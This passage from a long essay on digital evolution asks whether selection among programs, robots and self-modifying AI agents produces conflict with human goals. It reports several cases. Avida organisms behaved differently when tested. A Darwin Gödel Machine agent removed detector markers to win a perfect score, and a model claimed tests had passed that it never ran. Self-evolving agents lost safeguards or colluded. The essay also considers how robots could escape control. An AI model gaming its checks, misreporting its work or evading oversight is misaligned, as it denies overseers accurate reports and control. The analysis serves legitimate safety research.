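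Replicators didn't appear in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, though a variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. Replicators often took over when the researchers added one by hand, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10^60 attempts. Other sequences would also work, but apparently too few for one to appear in these runs.

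Random programs can produce a replicator sooner than the system Agüera y Arcas and colleagues studied, if about half the bytes in those programs are instructions. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, found this in *BFF* using a test that can detect a replicator before it spreads. On average, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs in the original system, 29 million completely random programs, and 450,000 random programs with the higher share of instructions. This changed the earlier explanation that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, rather than from random starting code or mutation.

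Replicators therefore need interaction to spread, though it is not an especially good way to find them. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on fragments copied earlier, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Chance can produce the first replicator, but that replicator becomes common only if it can reach and overwrite other programs.

### Robots that hide food

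Robot experiments are closer to breeding, because people write the fitness function and a computer does the copying. Selfishness can still appear without anyone intending it if the score counts how much food a robot finds but not how it treats the others.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that foraged in an arena with a source of food. Each robot could emit blue light, which the others could see with their cameras. Over the first few generations, the robots became good at finding the food but still flashed at random. A robot that stayed beside the food and flashed unintentionally showed its competitors where the food was.

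Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near food. After about 500 generations, according to Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, while about 10% emitted it there most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it.

"Deceive" is a strong word for this, because most of the robots had stopped giving away accurate information, which is different from sending false information, and none of them needed to represent what another robot knew. Hiding food also becomes less useful as more robots do it. Once the light is a poor guide to food, fewer rivals follow it, so a robot that still flashes loses less food to them. This may be why the behaviour never became universal.

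### Robots that share it

Floreano and Keller also worked on an experiment in which robots evolved to give food away. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule that altruism spreads when rb > c, where b is the benefit, c is the cost and r is the relatedness, meaning how much more genetically similar the altruist and the recipients are than individuals picked at random from the population. Dividing by b gives r > c/b, so altruism needs closer relatives as its cost rises relative to its benefit.

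Waibel and colleagues simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed eight food items towards a white wall. A simple neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it equally among the other seven. The researchers could set c and b by changing the value of kept and shared items. They set r by varying the mix of clones in each group.

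Take a group with seven clones of robot A and one unrelated robot, B. A robot picked at random is an A with probability 7/8, and six of an A's seven companions are also clones of A. Relatedness is therefore very close to

r = 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75

Suppose an item is worth 1 to a robot that keeps it and 4 in total to the others if the robot shares it. If r is 0.75, then rb = 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is more than the 1 the robot gives up, so sharing should spread. If r is only 0.25 and a kept item is worth 3, then rb = 1, which is less than the 3 the robot would give up, so keeping should spread instead.

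Waibel and colleagues tested 25 combinations of relatedness (r) and the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), evolving 20 populations for each over 500 generations. Sharing became common in every combination where r was greater than c/b, and rare in every one where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, the robots still shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but individual populations drifted in different directions.

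This result supports Hamilton's rule more strongly than it may seem to, because the rule predicted when altruism would evolve even though the robots didn't meet two assumptions biologists often use to derive it. Those assumptions are that each mutation has only a small effect and that genes act independently. The robots couldn't remember past encounters or treat their clones differently from others, so altruism didn't depend on recognising relatives or caring about them. But the simulation kept the cost and benefit of sharing the same no matter how many others shared, which Waibel and colleagues say is often untrue in nature.

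Relatedness also mattered in later simulations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, researchers paired robots with clones or with random, unrelated partners. The robots had no memory at this stage, so they couldn't return favours. Those paired with clones evolved to help often. In all ten simulations with unrelated partners, helping became very rare, and the best robots helped less than they would have by chance.

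The similarity that leads one individual to help another may not have to be genetic. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that learn from one another and can lower their own chances of survival to help the ones they share information with.

Unrelated individuals can also have a reason to cooperate when the helper benefits. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* calls this cooperation and uses "altruism" only for help that lowers the helper's fitness. In an earlier version of the foraging experiment, pushing a large token took at least two robots and raised the whole group's score, whereas pushing a small token raised only the score of the robot that pushed it. Winfield (2024) explains in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* that robots evolved to push together when the arena held only large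 tokens. When it held both kinds, unrelated robots went for the small ones, while related robots pushed the large ones together at some disadvantage to themselves.

### When exploitation pays

Exploitation evolved where organisms were competing and one could reach something useful that another had. In Tierra, organisms exploited their neighbours' copying code and later their processor time. In the random soup, they exploited their neighbours' memory. Mitri's robots could use their rivals' light to find food. The exploiters didn't have to be sophisticated or be rewarded for harming others. Avida's protected memory prevented the kind of exploitation seen in Tierra because organisms couldn't reach their neighbours' code.

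Altruism evolved when enough of the benefit went to relatives. Tierra's cooperators are harder to explain this way. Ray thought they evolved because the organisms around them were so closely related. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule (r) is relative to the population average, so neighbours in a population of nearly identical organisms needn't be related in that sense. Ray's observation about size suggests a simpler explanation, that each organism gained by relying on its neighbours because it could then be shorter. That would make it cooperation rather than altruism, and would help explain why the cheats did so well, since they benefited from the arrangement without contributing to it.

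These results support Hendrycks's argument that copies of the same program could easily evolve to cooperate. They give less support to his conclusion about people, because every victim in these experiments was another program or robot. Tierra's parasites ran their neighbours' code but could not reach anything that belonged to Ray. In another experiment, however, some Avida organisms adapted to a researcher's actions by evolving to behave differently during tests.

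## What evolved programs did with goals that people set

Breeders can't select for a purpose directly. They select for something they can measure, such as a test score, and hope that the programs that do well on it also do what people want. The Price equation, which came up earlier in the dispute over docility, shows when this hope fails. When copies are exact, it takes the form

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) / mean of w

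where w is the number of copies a program leaves and z is any trait of interest, such as the amount of useful work it does.

Suppose that a company copies programs in proportion to their test scores. Honest programs score 70 and do 70 units of real work. Gaming programs have some trick that suits the test, so they score 90 but do only 40 units. If each kind makes up half the population, the mean score is 80 and the mean amount of real work is 55. The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means:

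(70 × 70 + 90 × 40)/2 − 80 × 55 = 4,250 − 4,400 = −150

Dividing by the mean score of 80 gives −1.875, so mean real work falls from 55 to 53.125 in one generation. The gaming programs' share rises to 90/160, or 56.25%, and the mean score rises from 80 to 81.25. Anyone who watches only the score will see progress. After ten generations, the gaming programs make up about 92.5% of the population, the mean score is 88.5, and mean real work is about 42.

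The company could inspect some programs and refuse to copy any it catches gaming, but the honest programs would leave more copies than the gaming ones only if it caught more than two in nine of the gaming ones.

In this example, the programs that game the score do nothing to the programs that do the task as intended, and the problem is the score itself. An engineer who tried designs one at a time and kept the highest scorer would also end up with a program that games the score. This suggests that in real cases, if a search without reproduction would find the same loophole, the bad measure explains the result and calling the programs self-interested adds nothing. A lineage's evolutionary interest adds to the explanation only when programs can gain copies in a way that the score doesn't reward.

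### Loopholes in the score

Most of the misspecified fitness functions that Lehman and colleagues collected are plainly bad measures. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could move across land. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time, and some added a somersault. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

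GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scores each program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare outputs with, so it gave a perfect mark to that program and all its rivals. Self-interest is a particularly poor explanation for the deletion, because it gave the program no advantage over the others.

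Competition mattered more in a student tournament at the University of Texas in 1997. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board, and one entered an evolved neural network. It often began by choosing a square extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The scoring was a flawed proxy for playing well because it counted a crash as a win, but the trick also required an opponent that could crash.

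Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitri and her colleagues in which foraging robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food. Some of their competitors then evolved to shine blue light beside the poison. The score measured what the researchers intended, which was how well each robot found food and avoided poison. The fault lay in the competition, since a robot foraging alone would have had no other robot to mislead.

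### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria, of Michigan State University, was studying how Avida's organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can adapt by becoming more robust to mutations, but also by performing rewarded tasks that speed up their copying. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to stop the copying rate from improving.

Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

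Ofria eventually found out why. The test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers, and they had evolved not to copy themselves at all when they received those numbers. They passed the test, then copied quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms received outside the test, so that they could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks randomly, only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during the test, and if it survived, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment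 ran, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The random strategy worked because each mutant faced a single test. Under continuous tracking, the system tests each organism repeatedly, and one with a 50% chance of passing each test will survive ten tests about once in 1,000 attempts.

Evolutionary interest explains more of Ofria's case than a bad measure does. His test was certainly a bad proxy, because it measured copying under conditions that differed detectably from ordinary life. That explains how the organisms got past him, but not why the population kept changing in ways that defeated his measures, even after he had improved them. In the GenProg cases, the score itself rewarded the loophole, whereas Ofria's rule never rewarded fast copying, which he was trying to prevent. The pressure came from the organisms' own reproduction, which favoured any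 variant that copied faster and still passed the test.

It doesn't follow that the organisms had a goal, since neither trick requires an organism to represent the test.

### Programs that became harder to change

Evolutionary interest can also cause trouble when people control all the copying and the score is sound. Researchers who bred computer programs by score found that the programs kept growing until they took so long to run that evolution became very slow. Much of the code was junk that the researchers could delete without changing what the programs did.

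Junk code has an advantage because most random changes to a working program damage it. Suppose that each copy undergoes one random change, and that a change to any useful instruction ruins it. A program with 50 useful instructions and 50 junk ones will produce intact copies half the time. One with the same 50 useful instructions and 150 junk ones will do so three-quarters of the time. The two programs have the same score, but the longer one leaves 1.5 times as many working descendants. (The short form of the Price equation misses this effect because it assumes that copies are exact. The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and offspring.)

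This growth conflicts with the breeder's purpose because it uses up memory and processor time and slows further improvement, since most changes now fall on code that does nothing. A similar conflict arose when researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate. They expected better results, but the population stopped mutating, which protected the existing organisms and prevented them from improving.

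Lehman and colleagues say, figuratively, that evolution has its own "agenda" in such cases. They are right that correcting the score wouldn't be enough, because the programs gain descendants by protecting the score they already have, whatever it measures.

### How common such cases are

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection can show that evolved programs exploit bad measures in many different systems and how they do it, but not how often, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened.

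The published record may also understate the problem, because researchers usually report the version of an experiment that worked and leave out earlier attempts that a loophole spoiled. Loopholes that nobody notices also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This ranking doesn't show how often surprises occur, and they suggest surveying researchers as a first step towards measuring that.

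The researchers usually fixed the problem in the end, but these are the cases in which someone noticed it, so we should also be careful about concluding that such problems usually get fixed.

### Breeding agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) bred AI agents that modify themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

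Each agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which supplies its instructions and tools. The model stays fixed and only the surrounding code evolves. Starting from one simple agent, the system repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its code to make a new agent.
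3. The system scores the new agent on the tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive.

Low-scoring agents stay in the archive and still have some chance of reproducing. This was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real faults in software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark. The agent bred on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent. The agent bred on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. So the score was a reasonable proxy for programming ability here, and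 breeding largely produced what the breeders wanted.

A second experiment went less well. Zhang and colleagues tried to breed agents that didn't make up tool results. When given a very long record of earlier work, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool's results without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the detector took them as a sign that the model was imitating a tool's output.

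One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting invented results and trying to remove them. Another got a perfect score after two modifications in its lineage, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when it wasn't hidden.

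The proxy was flawed because it counted the absence of markers as evidence that the model was using its tools honestly. A language model wrote the cheat in a single step, so competition among the agents wasn't needed to produce it, but selection could then have spread it. If an agent's chance of becoming a parent were strictly proportional to its score, the cheating agent would be about 20% more likely to reproduce than the agent that scored 1.67.

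It isn't clear that the change was an attempt to cheat. A comment in the modified code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, a normal thing for a programmer to do. Selection would have favoured the change either way, so we can't tell from the high score whether the agent had a goal of deceiving anyone.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people set the benchmarks and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild, so this is still breeding. He is right about this version, in which Zhang and colleagues also kept the archive and the choice of parents outside the agents' control. They suggest that later versions could let agents modify both.

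Some successors have changed other parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides selection with a measure based on whole lines of descent, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, which makes the procedure for self-modification editable too. Letting agents edit the rule that chooses parents would be a more important change. An agent could then gain copies without improving its score, and evolutionary interest would begin to matter as it did in Ofria's experiment.

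### Agents that learn from their own experience

Researchers also use "self-evolving" for a single agent that changes as it works, for example by saving notes on what succeeded. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied the unintended effects of such changes. In one simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a memory of its customers' ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its behaviour on the researchers' test questions suddenly became much worse.

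Ratings were a bad proxy for good service, and the agent learned to raise them at the company's expense. This is a conflict over purpose, but it has little to do with natural selection, because there was only one agent and nothing was copying it.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models written records of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance, followed by a new request. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose an action that fitted the records but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the records. Telling the models to treat the records as references rather than rules reduced the figure to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the 40 cases themselves, so these percentages measure how easily a misleading history can affect a model, but not how often agents will acquire one.

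Other changes weakened safety even though no reward was obviously misleading. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. In another test, a program spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps that an agent used for coding, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final sequence produced three answers and combined them, and Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that could be the most dangerous one. In both tests, the score measured success at coding, and refusing harmful requests did not raise it.

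*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes similar changes as a drift towards "self-interested" strategies. In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a software tool, which lost it 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents practised on easy problems, where the tool was rarely worth the larger deduction, before Han and colleagues tested them on hard ones.

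One model that the researchers had trained to use the tool used it on 57.3% of the hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five rounds of practice. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Under the experiment's scoring, its average reward per hard problem fell from about 2.47 units to about 1.97, because it saved around 0.2 units by using the tool less but lost 0.7 by giving fewer correct answers. "Self-interested" is therefore the wrong word for the agent, which became worse at getting its own reward by carrying over a habit from problems where that habit worked.

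The word fits their second experiment better, in which eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, but if too few did, it shrank by 20%. The other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding therefore pays, on average, when the chance of success is above one half. Each agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training against it cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the rate then climbed as the agents saw collusion succeed. When it needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

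The agents were responding to their own payoffs and to one another, so a misleading score doesn't fully explain their behavior. But nobody copied the richer agents or deleted the poorer ones, and Han and colleagues had decided in advance that successful collusion would be profitable. The experiment shows that training may not stop agents from breaking a rule when they can all see that doing so is profitable. It doesn't show that selfishness appears without such a reward.

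### Safeguards that the score doesn't measure

Selection can also remove something valuable because the score doesn't measure its value. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that edit the instructions and rules around a fixed language model and keep an edit if it improves their results on a batch of tasks. In one set-up, an agent's notes contained login details for several people, and four overlapping rules discouraged it from using the wrong person's. For the main model tested, two of these rules were each enough alone, so deleting either one caused almost no visible harm as long as the other remained.

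The researchers ran 411 series of edits and proposed the deletions themselves in 393 of them, to see which deletions selection would accept. In the login experiment, a simple system that kept any version with a higher score accepted 48% of the deletions, and five of its six series ended with too few rules to prevent misuse. Most of this was chance, because the deletions made little real difference to the score and a lucky batch could get one accepted. A stricter system, which required a statistically significant improvement, accepted only 4%, and all six of its series stayed protected against misuse.

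The stricter system did much worse when safeguards actually lowered the score. In a simulated computer maintenance job with a limit of three steps per task, the main model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% without any. Even under the stricter system, 7 of 12 series lost their protection.

More accurate measurement can make the loss of a safeguard more likely. When a safeguard reduced success by 15 percentage points, testing each edit on 20 tasks left all six series protected, but testing on 40 tasks left none. The larger test was better at detecting that the agent succeeded more often without the safeguard. Before running the tests, So and colleagues predicted this effect, although 49 of the 177 predictions they registered for the whole study failed.

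The damage may appear only later. One edited set of rules led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% when the researchers reused it with a weaker model. The rules disappeared because keeping them had a downside and the score did not reward having a backup, not because of self-interest. So and colleagues preserved the safeguards by making the safety rules uneditable, or by testing each new version with one safeguard removed at a time.

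Bad traits can also spread along with good ones. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. Saving skills made the agents more useful in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, but in 17 of the 21 it made them do more harm when given malicious tasks. After a single successful attempt, an agent could save an unsafe step as part of a useful procedure. Similarly, in biology, a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a helpful one.

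*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience, over as many as 800 steps. The main cause was experience that emphasised carrying out tasks.

Nobody knows how common this is outside experiments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing studies don't establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. It recommends giving agents harmless candidate changes, testing them against fixed safety questions, and recording which changes selection rejected as well as which it kept. Those records would include the total number of changes tested, which is missing from the anecdotes from digital evolution. The survey also discusses a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system can't keep evolving, stay completely isolated, and keep its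 safety unchanged all at once. It treats this as a constraint for designers to consider rather than a law that holds for every system.

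## Whether confinement prevents conflict

Confinement could fail if evolving code escaped its virtual machine or did harm from inside it. The history of computer viruses helps show whether evolving code could survive outside. A version of Tierra that Ray ran across a network in the 1990s shows what can go wrong without any code escaping.

### Is ordinary machine code too brittle to evolve?

In *Living Together*, Ray imagined digital organisms colonising the computers on the major networks, but called this "highly unlikely". He thought normal machine languages were probably too brittle for evolution, though he said nobody had tested this. A virtual machine confines only the organisms written for it. If someone rewrote one to run directly on a real processor, it could spread like any other virus, and only the brittleness of the machine language would stop it from adapting.

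Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, largely agreed with Ray about the language. They wrote that only a fraction of a percent of mutations are harmless in x86, the machine language of most personal computers, whereas a population evolves best when 10% to 40% are harmless. Harmless mutations matter because a new ability often needs several changes, and a lineage has to survive while it collects them.

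They also knew of no malware (harmful software such as viruses and worms) that had evolved new abilities without its authors' help. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the three researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Some viruses rewrite their code every time they copy themselves, but this changes only how the code looks, so a defence that recognises what the virus does will work against every copy.

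But random damage has occasionally helped a virus. In one case, damage to a nonessential part of the CIH virus left most scanners unable to recognise it. In another, a fault in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are scripts hidden in documents, and produced thousands of variants. Some could still copy themselves because their code skipped errors.

The altered CIH virus passed its change on to its copies, and the change helped them survive. Malware on ordinary computers has therefore met Lewontin's three conditions, at least briefly, and Ray's claim is too strong if it means that selection can't happen there at all. But a single lucky change that hid existing code is far from the evolution of a new ability. Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could avoid the brittleness if its programmers designed it to vary in larger, working pieces. They didn't build such a program,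 and they thought its evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

Sperl (2011), in *Taking the redpill*, tested self-copying programs on real PCs. He estimated that a program in plain x86 tolerated 11.5% of mutations, and that a second program, written in a language less easily broken by mutations, tolerated 42%. The second program translated itself into x86 as it ran. These figures are not very reliable, because the first is based on ten surviving mutations and the counts Sperl prints for the second program give just over 60%. He didn't show that either program had evolved a new function.

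In his first long run, every program was an identical clone after about a hundred generations, because a mutation had disabled the code that caused mutations. In Tierra, the system itself imposes mutations, so organisms cannot turn them off. Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, so a program on one must introduce its own errors to evolve, and a descendant that stops doing so leaves more working copies. Evolving software that escaped might therefore soon stop evolving, unless scanners were searching for it and new variants had an advantage because they looked different.

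All of this concerns random changes. A language model can write changes that work, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so brittleness is much less of an obstacle to software that includes a language model. Such software already runs on ordinary computers, and some of it has copied itself in the tests that Müller and colleagues cite. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. People trained these models, so neither the copying nor the break-ins came from evolution in the wild, but they show that Ray's argument from brittleness is unreliable for such software.

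### Tierra on a network

In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) planned to give digital organisms more room by running Tierra on thousands of volunteers' computers. He hoped this would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when many kinds of complex animals appeared. On a single computer, a short program that copied itself quickly could always beat a longer, more complicated one. A network would have fast and slow machines, some busy and some idle, and Ray expected these differences to favor organisms that could sense conditions and choose where to go.

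The organisms would never use the real network directly. To send a message or a copy of itself, an organism would run an instruction on its virtual processor. The simulation software, which doesn't evolve, would then pass the data to another copy of Tierra. Ray also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert, to review the project.

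Ray compared this arrangement to e-mail. People are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, he wrote, but the messages they send do no harm to the network because they are only data. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because data can do harm once a program runs it or a person acts on it. E-mail has spread viruses and been used to trick people into giving away their passwords.

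Trials began in 1996, and the system quickly crashed when Ray's team first turned mutation on. The mutated organisms used instructions that nobody had properly tested, which exposed faults in the simulation software. A crash stops the organisms too, so it is far from an escape. But the confinement depended on that software being correct, and mutation produces combinations of instructions that a programmer wouldn't think of.

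Congestion was the more serious problem. Each organism could request data on how busy other machines were, and it sent a new request if its data was too old. Mutations often damaged the code that checked the data's age, and the damaged organisms kept sending requests. Early in a run, the number of requests grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The team made each request use ten times as much processor time and eventually removed the instruction for sending them. By early 1997 they were using about 140 machines in Japan, Europe and the United States, and on 14 February they received a complaint that Tierra was flooding the network. They went back to local tests. When they tried again at full scale in August, Tierra made up as much as half of all traffic in and out of some sites.

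No organism had left its virtual machine, but people had less network capacity for their own use. A fixed allowance of memory and processor time doesn't protect a resource that the owner forgot to limit or limited too loosely. The organisms making endless requests were broken and, as far as anyone could tell, weren't following their evolutionary interest.

### How much the organisms evolved

For more than a year the network made the organisms simpler. Ray's team had written an ancestor with two types of "cell", meaning parts of the program that run at the same time and do different jobs. One type copied the organism. The other compared machines to find a good place for the organism's offspring, but evolution kept removing it. *Non-functional Sensory System*, one of Ray's reports on the project, describes a typical organism that had lost its sensing code and ran only 125 of the 4,352 bytes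 in its genome.

The cause was a bug that let all the organisms see only about the first fifteen machines on the list. After the team fixed it in November 1997, the sensing cells survived. Ray (1998) reports that some genes were duplicated and that the two copies then diverged in structure and function, which biologists consider an important way for complex genomes to evolve. Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, described organisms roaming 150 computers around the world, but Ray reports that the successful run used sixty machines inside his institute in Japan.

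Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing cells had divided their work between two types, bringing the total to three cell types. He acknowledged that this was modest. The original Tierra had always ended in permanent stagnation, and he wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments".

Ray's accounts of the trials describe crashes and congestion but no escapes. This is good evidence that a virtual machine can contain organisms that do little more than copy themselves and pick a destination, but weak evidence about more capable organisms, which nobody had managed to evolve.

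### Outputs, peripherals and operators

Ray's plan for the reserve also involved taking organisms out of it. Biologists would capture the useful ones, then breed and neuter them for sale. He suggested that the finished software might then be translated into code that runs directly on the customer's machine, to make it faster. The virtual machine would no longer confine the neutered program, which would do anything it already did on a real computer instead.

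Ray thought buyers wouldn't need to check a program's code because they could judge it by its behavior. Someone raising a guard dog can't inspect its brain, but they can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. This approach is sensible for a dog but riskier for a program from a population that people have been testing. Ofria's organisms evolved to behave one way in his test and another outside it, so a buyer could install a program that had passed every check and still get a conflict over purpose.

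People can also affect confined organisms through a computer's peripherals. The team didn't want to annoy the owners of the computers, so they made Tierra sleep for 20 minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. An organism that moved to a machine where Tierra was asleep died, so people's working habits affected which organisms survived. Ray had promised in his proposal that the organisms would have no way to sense real machines, but they could sense how fast each copy of Tierra was running, which was nearly equivalent. He had expected some to migrate around the planet and stay on the night side, and Blakeslee reports that they did tend to go to machines left idle at night.

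Avoiding a computer that someone is using is harmless, but selection through the same connection could also favour behaviour that suits people less.

The remaining way for conflict to arise is through the people running the experiment. Two users asked the team to remove Tierra, possibly because their load meters showed the processor fully occupied. The team didn't think Tierra noticeably slowed the machines, but they made it sleep and made it less conspicuous. These changes were considerate, and they also made owners less likely to remove the organisms. The organisms did nothing to bring the changes about; the researchers wanted the experiment to continue.

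If complex organisms began to evolve, Ray wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the network. He also expected that people would keep donating processor time only if they benefited from it. So people would have become more committed to keeping the organisms running as the organisms grew more capable and useful, which is also when someone might have had the best reason to stop them.

### Robots that reproduce

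A virtual machine cannot confine evolving robots, because their bodies act directly on the physical world. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, point out that such robots could do serious harm with no more intelligence than an animal, especially in large numbers. They compare the danger of uncontrolled multiplication to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect matters much. Robots bred for a task might also find harmful ways of doing it, such as taking houses apart for the stone. Robots that came to understand situations better than people do might arrange people's lives for them, as a parent does for a child, even if they did so kindly.

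Robots are easier to control in one respect, since they can't copy themselves by finding free memory. When Eiben and colleagues wrote, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its own processor, battery, sensors and motors. A robot's "genome" was a digital file, and industrial arms had to assemble the robot from printed and ready-made parts. Eiben and colleagues therefore recommend allowing reproduction only in a few central facilities. Staff there could limit the number of robots, examine each genome before building the robot, test the new robots, and shut the process down with a "kill switch". The facilities could also depend on an ingredient whose supply people control.

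People can limit the number of robots by guarding the factory that makes them, but they can't easily stop a robot from affecting the world once it leaves. A virtual machine blocks most of a program's effects on the world, but a program that escapes needs no factory to make more copies of itself.

Eiben and colleagues don't expect central reproduction to be foolproof, though they consider it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce. They think robots are more likely to stop reporting data about themselves, which people could partly prevent by fitting each robot with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Designers might also give the robots safe values, but mutation could remove these, so people would need to check every new robot.

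Of the escape routes described, the one that seems hardest to block depends on human affection. If people grow fond of robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds, they may give those robots extra energy, let them reproduce, or hesitate to switch them off. Some people might also conclude that a population of evolved robots is a form of life that deserves protection, which would make using the kill switch a moral question as well as a practical one. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because nobody had yet built robots that could reproduce and evolve in the world without close human help.

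### When control selects for evasion

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control of an evolving population "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", just as the widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. The argument is sound under certain conditions, which a small calculation can identify.

Suppose that one program in a million has some trait that helps it survive a purge. Each purge spares 1% of the ordinary programs and 10% of the resistant ones, so it multiplies the odds of resistance by 10%/1%, or ten. If the population grows back to its old size each time, with both kinds copying equally fast, then after n purges

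odds = 10^n / 999,999

The person running the purges will notice very little at first, because only one in a thousand organisms is resistant after three purges. About half are resistant after six, and about 91% after seven.

Now suppose the population starts at one billion, with 1,000 resistant programs, and can't grow back. The odds change in the same way, but soon no programs are left.

| Purges | Resistant share | Population if it regrows | Expected survivors if it can't |
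|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 billion | about 10 million |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1 billion | about 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 billion | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 1 billion | about 10 |
| 5 | 9% | 1 billion | about 0.1 |
| 6 | 50% | 1 billion | about 0.002 |

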